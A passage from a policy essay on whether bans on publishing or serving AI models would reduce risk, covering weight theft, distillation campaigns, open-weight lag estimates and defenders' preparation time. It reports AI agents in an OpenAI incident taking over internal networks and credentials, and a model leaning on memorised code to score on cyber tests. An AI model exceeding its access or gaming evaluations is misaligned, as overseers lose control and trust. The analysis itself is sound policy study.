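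As with Hugging Face, neither ban would have prevented Anthropic's three incidents. All the models were closed, so a publication ban would not have affected them. A service ban would have cut off Opus 4.7's customers and the selected partners using Mythos 5, but Anthropic could still have run the tests. Its own staff were using the models without the normal safeguards, which the company says would have blocked the attacks.

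A publication ban with compulsory testing could lead to more incidents like these, because testers would have to run each model without its filters. The testing site would therefore need strong security. If the wording of a service ban also stopped outside evaluators from using the model, the developer would be the only one testing it.

### Theft and leaks

A developer can lose control of a closed model without deciding to release it. Meta gave its Llama weights only to applicants it approved, but they leaked in 2023, probably through one of those recipients. An order not to make the weights public would not have prevented the leak, since Meta was already trying to keep them private, but an order not to transfer them to anyone outside the company could have. A service ban would not have stopped people from using the leaked model, because they were running it themselves.

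Employees are another risk. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with passing stolen AI trade secrets to two companies in China. Trade secrets can include training methods and chip designs as well as weights, and a competitor who learns how to train a model may not need its weights. Neither ban adds much to the laws that already forbid such theft.

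The July attack also exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's own security. After the agents finished with Hugging Face, they turned back to OpenAI's internal networks. By 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster and had reached credentials for its cloud services. OpenAI doesn't report that they took any model weights. But in response it quarantined the research model's weights and tightened access to weights in general, so it evidently thought its earlier controls were too loose. The technical report also warns that human attackers may start using groups of agents like these.

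Anthropic says the tests in its three incidents ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. This kind of separation limits what an escaped agent can reach, but it protects less against an employee whose job requires access to the weights.

Limiting how much data servers can send out makes a large model slower to steal over a network. If the servers that store a model the size of Kimi K3 could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 156 days to copy the 1,560-gigabyte file, which would give the security team time to notice. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying away a disk, and it works best for a model in internal use, since a popular service has to send far more data to its customers.

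A publication ban would give people a reason to steal models they could otherwise have downloaded for free. A complete service ban could reduce the risk of theft, because a developer with no customers can delete the copies of its model that it keeps with cloud companies. A service ban that covered only some customers would leave those copies in place.

### Distillation

A competitor can also acquire some of a closed model's abilities without getting its weights. It sends the stronger model, usually called the teacher, a large number of prompts and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers one token at a time. For each token, the training program calculates:

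loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

The program adjusts the student's weights to lower the average loss. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it gives 90%, the loss is 0.11. After training on enough examples, the student also answers new questions more like the teacher would.

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude in violation of Anthropic's terms. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

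That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could reach, so a single account might not have looked suspicious. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because they sent tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same few abilities. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against criteria, and a student model could learn from those grades by trial and error. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

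None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. The Chinese government replied later, after American officials made a similar accusation about Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

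eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that on 8 September US agencies named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the campaigns had begun by late 2024 and had also used GPT, Gemini and Grok, and they thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

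Anthropic's evidence is fairly specific. The company says account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check this without the data, but several accusers have now described similar activity. The evidence that distillation made the Chinese models good is weaker. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry. Researchers cited in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) found no evidence for the claim about Kimi K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations instead.

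The dates also leave room for doubt about Kimi K3. If the Fable model that Moonshot allegedly distilled was Fable 5, Moonshot could have used public access only for three days in June and then from 1 July, about two weeks before Kimi K3 launched. The June order had blocked public access for about half of the time between the launches of Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers for a late stage of training, but it could hardly have built most of Kimi K3 from them in the time that access was open.

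A complete service ban closes this route because competitors can no longer query the teacher model, though they keep the answers they have already saved. Limiting access to approved customers would also make large-scale distillation difficult, provided that none of them resold access. A ban on one territory would be much less effective. Anthropic already refused to sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and the accused laboratories allegedly got around this restriction through resellers. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so closing a few of them made little difference.

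A publication ban would not prevent campaigns like these, since they all used models whose weights nobody had published. It might still make such campaigns harder for a model that would otherwise be open-weight. A competitor with downloaded weights can generate as many answers as its computers allow, without paying the developer or being monitored. If the model is available only through an API, the developer can at least charge for the answers, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts.

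A complete service ban would be a very disruptive way to stop distillation, because every legitimate customer would lose access too. The US government has looked for a narrower approach. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration accused Moonshot of copying while defending open-weight models and what Michael Kratsios called "legitimate AI distillation". In April, Kratsios had argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation.

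### A model made only for the state

A developer could also give a closed model to its own government without telling the public that it exists. In his July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army for drones and to the Ministry of State Security for surveillance and repression. His first concern was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority. His second was misuse by criminals or terrorists. He argued that whether the weights are open doesn't matter for the first concern.

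Amodei is right that neither ban would cover this, because the developer would publish nothing and have no ordinary customers. China's draft export rules wouldn't apply because the weights would stay in China, and no government is likely to enforce a ban against its own army. The same would be true of a secret model in any other country, although Amodei is concerned about authoritarian ones.

He gives less evidence that such a model is likely. He cites an American intelligence assessment that other powers' progress in AI is challenging the United States, which is a much broader claim. Training a leading model also takes many advanced chips and skilled people, so a government would struggle to hide the project completely. But other countries might notice the data centre without learning what it was training.

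Amodei prefers chip controls because, he argues, China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the United States. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but he opposes a ban on open-weight models, which would protect the company most directly. His case depends on how quickly China can increase its chip production and how much it can do with fewer chips.

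Banning releases could make secret models harder to notice. American evaluators learned how capable GLM-5.2 was by testing it after Z.ai published it. If Chinese developers could neither publish weights nor serve foreign customers, other governments would have to rely more on spying and on what the companies chose to announce. The developers would also lose foreign income, which might make them more dependent on contracts with their own government.

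### Orders that would apply before release

Several other kinds of order would cover what the two bans leave out:

- A limit on training, such as a licence for runs above a set number of operations, would stop a developer from making the model in the first place.
- Rules for internal use could require live monitoring of tests, which OpenAI now requires when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.
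- An emergency rule could require staff to stop a run if they can't quickly rule out a serious alarm, and OpenAI now gives them 30 minutes to do so.
- A duty to investigate incidents could let outside experts run the models involved and study their training data, as METR has proposed.
- Security requirements could limit how many people and companies hold the weights and how much data can leave the servers that store them.
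- Identity checks on resellers and large accounts would make distillation harder without cutting off every customer.
- Controls on chips could limit how powerful a model another state can train in secret, and an agreement between states could add inspections of data centres.

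## How long would a ban keep a capability out of reach?

A ban removes one source of a capability, but people who want it can use another model or wait for the next one. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools. If a criminal can get the same help from a model published last month, releasing a second model adds little risk. The NTIA assessed marginal risk in 2024 before it decided against restricting model weights.

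The marginal risk of a release may be high on its first day and almost zero six months later, when several other models can do the same things. A government that blocks the release prevents the extra harm that would have happened in between. A ban on one release therefore delays access only until the first comparable release that it doesn't cover.

### Calculating the delay

The length of the delay depends on two dates:

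delay = date of the first comparable release outside the ban − date of the first comparable release if there were no ban

"Comparable" means good enough for the task that worries the government and cheap enough for the same people to use. A leak also counts as a release.

In an invented example, three developers plan to publish weights with the same dangerous ability, the first in month 5, the second in month 6 and the third in month 9. The middle column shows what a publication ban would achieve. The right-hand column is for a case where all three developers already sell online access to a model with that ability and the government imposes a service ban.

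| Developers the ban stops | Delay from a publication ban | Delay from a service ban |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 1 month | None |
| Only the second | None | None |
| The first and second | 4 months | None |
| All three | Until someone outside the ban publishes | Until someone outside the ban offers access or publishes weights |

Stopping only the second developer causes no delay, but stopping it as well as the first adds three months. A service ban causes no delay until it covers every comparable rival, although customers of a banned service still have the inconvenience of switching. A rival's model might not really be comparable for a criminal who finds its safeguards harder to get past.

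Officials don't know these dates in advance. If they thought the second developer was equally likely to publish in month 6 or to give up, a ban on the first would delay the capability by one month or four, an average of two and a half. The ban may also change the dates, because the second developer might hurry to win the users the first has lost, or hold back for fear of being banned too.

### Three cases from 2026

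Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. The model scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. DeepSeek V3.2, published the previous December, scores 146.5. If a difference of less than two points doesn't matter, a ban on Kimi K2.5 would not have delayed access to this level of capability. If only an equal or higher score counts, the ban would have delayed access by ten weeks, until Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April. The margins of error on these scores are several points wide, so we can't tell from them which answer is right.

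The delay from a ban can be easier to estimate for a single skill. ExploitBench tests how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scored Kimi K3 at 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3, whose weights came out about a month after Kimi K3's. The two scores may come from different test set-ups, but the gap is large. A ban on Kimi K3's weights alone would probably have delayed access to this skill by about a month.

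Both developers are Chinese, so the Chinese government could have stopped them, but the American government could not. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if Mythos-level models are risky, China won't want them to be open either. China's draft export rules would give its government a way to keep such models from being released openly, at least those the rules cover.

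The third case is a service ban, the June order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which a source had described as "Mythos-like", became available to the public 27 days later, on 9 July. If the two models were comparable, the order could have kept the public from such a model for at most 27 days, even if Anthropic had never restored Fable 5. The wait might have been only two weeks if the government had not also asked OpenAI to limit its launch.

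### How far do open-weight models trail?

When an ability appears first in a closed model, a publication ban has no release to block until a developer is ready to publish weights with the same ability. This delay is the open-weight lag. On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it averaged four months.

Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the older one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

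That rule favors open-weight models. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber abilities. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

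AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks also have no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. It had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

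Most of the autumn estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 16 October finding that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber tests, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models six and a half months behind America's across dozens of tests. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months.

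### Why the estimates differ

These figures don't form a single series, so they don't show that the lag grew from four months in May to nine in November.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight model with best model overall, on general ability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, July | Leading open-weight models with closed ones, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
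| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 with closed models, on cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, autumn | Best Chinese models with best American ones | 6.5 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November | A projection for Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

Comparing Chinese and American models is roughly the same as comparing open and closed ones, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese. But Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and some American companies, such as Thinking Machines Lab, publish weights. The nine-month figure is a projection by Tom's Hardware, which started from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and added the possible effects of chip controls and of defences against distillation, without explaining how it got to nine.

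Estimates of the lag also depend on which model is measured. CAISI (2026) reported on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, twice Epoch AI's figure for the same month. CAISI tested only that model, while Epoch AI used the best open-weight model on each day.

The choice of tests may matter even more. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the lag behind their unreleased models is longer.

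What a model remembers from training can distort cyber tests in particular. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by Irregular, the company that had provided Anthropic's test environment. Irregular planted security holes in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, code the model remembered from training contributed to the answer. The model could compare the altered program with the original it had already seen, which an attacker looking for an unknown hole can't do. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it isn't clear how much this changes the lag between closed and open models.

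The lag also depends on whether it is counted back from an open-weight model's release or forward from a closed model's launch. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and had the highest score on Epoch AI's index until Gemini 3 Pro overtook it on 18 November. Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, appears to have been the first open-weight model to score higher than GPT-5. Epoch AI's method, with the stricter rule, would put Kimi K2.6 about five months behind, because it counts from the day GPT-5 lost the lead. But Kimi K2.6 came out more than eight months after GPT-5's launch. A government that wants to know how long it has after a closed model's launch needs the longer figure.

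The forward lag is especially hard to predict after a sudden improvement. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 was already nine points higher on the same index, and the calculation can't show how long an open-weight model would need to close that gap.

Even after someone publishes a large model's weights, people without expensive chips have to wait for a smaller model with the same capability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards caught up with frontier models within a year. A hobbyist with a good desktop computer may therefore have to wait months longer than a criminal group that can rent a server.

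### Is the lag getting longer?

The measurements don't yet show a clear trend. On AISI's cyber tests, the lag shrank between 2025 and July 2026. On Epoch AI's general index, it grew to four months, from an average of three between January 2023 and October 2025. The Artificial Analysis index also shows a wider gap. GLM-5.2 trailed Fable 5 by nine points in June and, according to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Fable 5.2 by 18 in late November. But Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, which may account for some of the increase.

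The main argument that the lag will grow is that American controls will limit China's access to chips. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI computing power through remote access to chips abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. The American rule restricting remote access took effect on 19 November, so it can't explain the lag that Epoch AI measured in October.

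The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but was late, partly because of better defences against distillation. The new chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, may not appear until the middle of 2027.

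Chinese developers have some ways around the chip shortage. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may be able to rent computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Developers may also get more out of the chips they have. Z.ai says GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model it released in late November, performs as well as models three or four times its size. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this yet.

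If the lag does grow, each ban will keep a capability out of reach for longer. Suppose Moonshot is the only foreign developer likely to match an American open-weight model. If it releases a major model every six months, a US ban on publishing the American model can delay access to the capability by at most about six months. If the interval doubles, the delay could be up to a year. Chip controls and a publication ban would therefore strengthen each other.

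The lag also limits how long a country can hold its own developers back before foreign ones overtake them. Amodei made this argument about slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer about how far ahead the United States would need to be. Without a clear answer, people may respond to a longer lead by demanding an even longer one.

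### What users did while Fable 5 was offline

A service ban can fail because users move to a rival, including a foreign one. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, and that DeepSeek had taken a clear lead. These figures alone don't establish that the order that took Fable 5 offline caused the drop.

The dates don't support the claim that the order caused developers to move to open-weight models. The order came on 12 June, so only the last 18 days of the six-month period could show its effect. Fable 5 had gone on sale just three days before that. Developers had a simpler reason to move earlier in the year, since closed models were getting more expensive and open-weight ones were cheap. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 at about the time of the order, and that release would have drawn some users even without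 the order.

OpenRouter is built for switching between models, so its customers probably switch more readily than someone who pays for Claude.ai. The American companies' sales could also have grown while their share fell, if DeepSeek's sales grew faster.

The personal accounts provide some evidence, but not much. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, compared losing Fable 5 to losing a drug and called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative, but Dawn doesn't report that he moved to one. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, said large companies no longer buy from only one AI developer. If so, many of them could have switched quickly, and the nearest substitute was often another American model, such as Opus 4.8.

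To measure the order's effect, researchers would need daily figures on what Fable 5's customers used from 12 June to 1 July, and data on whether they returned to Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenRouter each have part of this information, but neither appears to have published it.

### When small risks add up

Judging each release by its marginal risk can allow a large total risk to build up. In a hypothetical example, ten developers publish models one after another, and each model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by one percentage point. Together they raise it by ten points, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

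This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it could point to another open-weight model that did about as well on most of the biology tests, and the next developer could point to gpt-oss.

A government could avoid this by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the models available on a certain date. It would then see the full ten points. It could also set one rule for every model with a certain ability, rather than deciding on each release separately. *Beyond the Binary* notes that if the decision is left to companies, one may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after minimal testing.

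The objection is a good reason to make rules that cover many developers, but a weaker reason to stop any one of them. Blocking the tenth model in the example prevents one point of risk, whatever baseline the government uses, because the other nine are already public. A fixed baseline also gives the government no power over developers abroad.

### What defenders gain from a delay

A delay of even a few months can help if defenders get the more capable model before attackers do. AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview to the Project Glasswing partners in spring 2026 tested this idea.

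The restriction seems to have kept one important skill scarce for a few months. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, which are programs that attack through a security hole. CAISI found GLM-5.2 still "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, so SecureWorld's *Alert* was premature when it argued on 1 July that GLM-5.2 had already undermined the restriction by letting anyone download a model in the same range.

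In August, GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's head start on that test had lasted less than five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has argued for controls on Chinese developers, so an outside team should repeat the comparison.

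Other skills took longer to reach open-weight models. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that required many dependent steps, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but Irregular had seen closed models begin to make the same kind of progress about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

It is less clear what the Glasswing partners achieved in that time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a sharp rise in disclosed security holes after Mythos. But according to a summary of Epoch AI's June analysis on the website jc-aiwiki, spending on the search rose at the same time. If companies pay for many more searches, they will find more holes even with an older model. A fair test would compare how many holes two similar teams find on the same budget, one using Mythos Preview and the other using the best public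 model.

Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was much shorter. Baptista and Chen quote a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before. When Z.ai announced the model, it also published a list of 2,436 security holes in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. Volunteers maintain many such projects, and two weeks is a short time to fix that many holes.

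Repairs can even help attackers for a while. When the makers of an open-source program like the Firefox browser fix a hole, they often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. An attacker can compare the old and new code, find the hole, and attack people who don't have the update yet. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who repair holes during a delay therefore also have to get the repairs to users quickly.

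How much a delay helps depends on how fast computers get the repair. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the computers still exposed get it each month. After one month 50% are exposed, and after four months about 6%. If only a tenth get it each month, 90% are exposed after one month and 66% after four. A four-month ban would therefore protect most of the computers in the first case but only about a third in the second.

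Hospitals and small public bodies are often among the slower defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open release who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A few more months of delay would hardly have helped the Greek government body whose four-year-old keys let Vapor Panda in. Money and staff to install repairs would probably help such organisations more than a longer ban.

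Defenders also need access to the model during the delay. A publication ban lets them use it through a host, but a complete service ban cuts them off too, as the June order did to the Glasswing partners. A government that wants to give defenders time should therefore arrange their access before it issues the order, and check during the delay how many of the vulnerabilities they find have been patched on users' machines.
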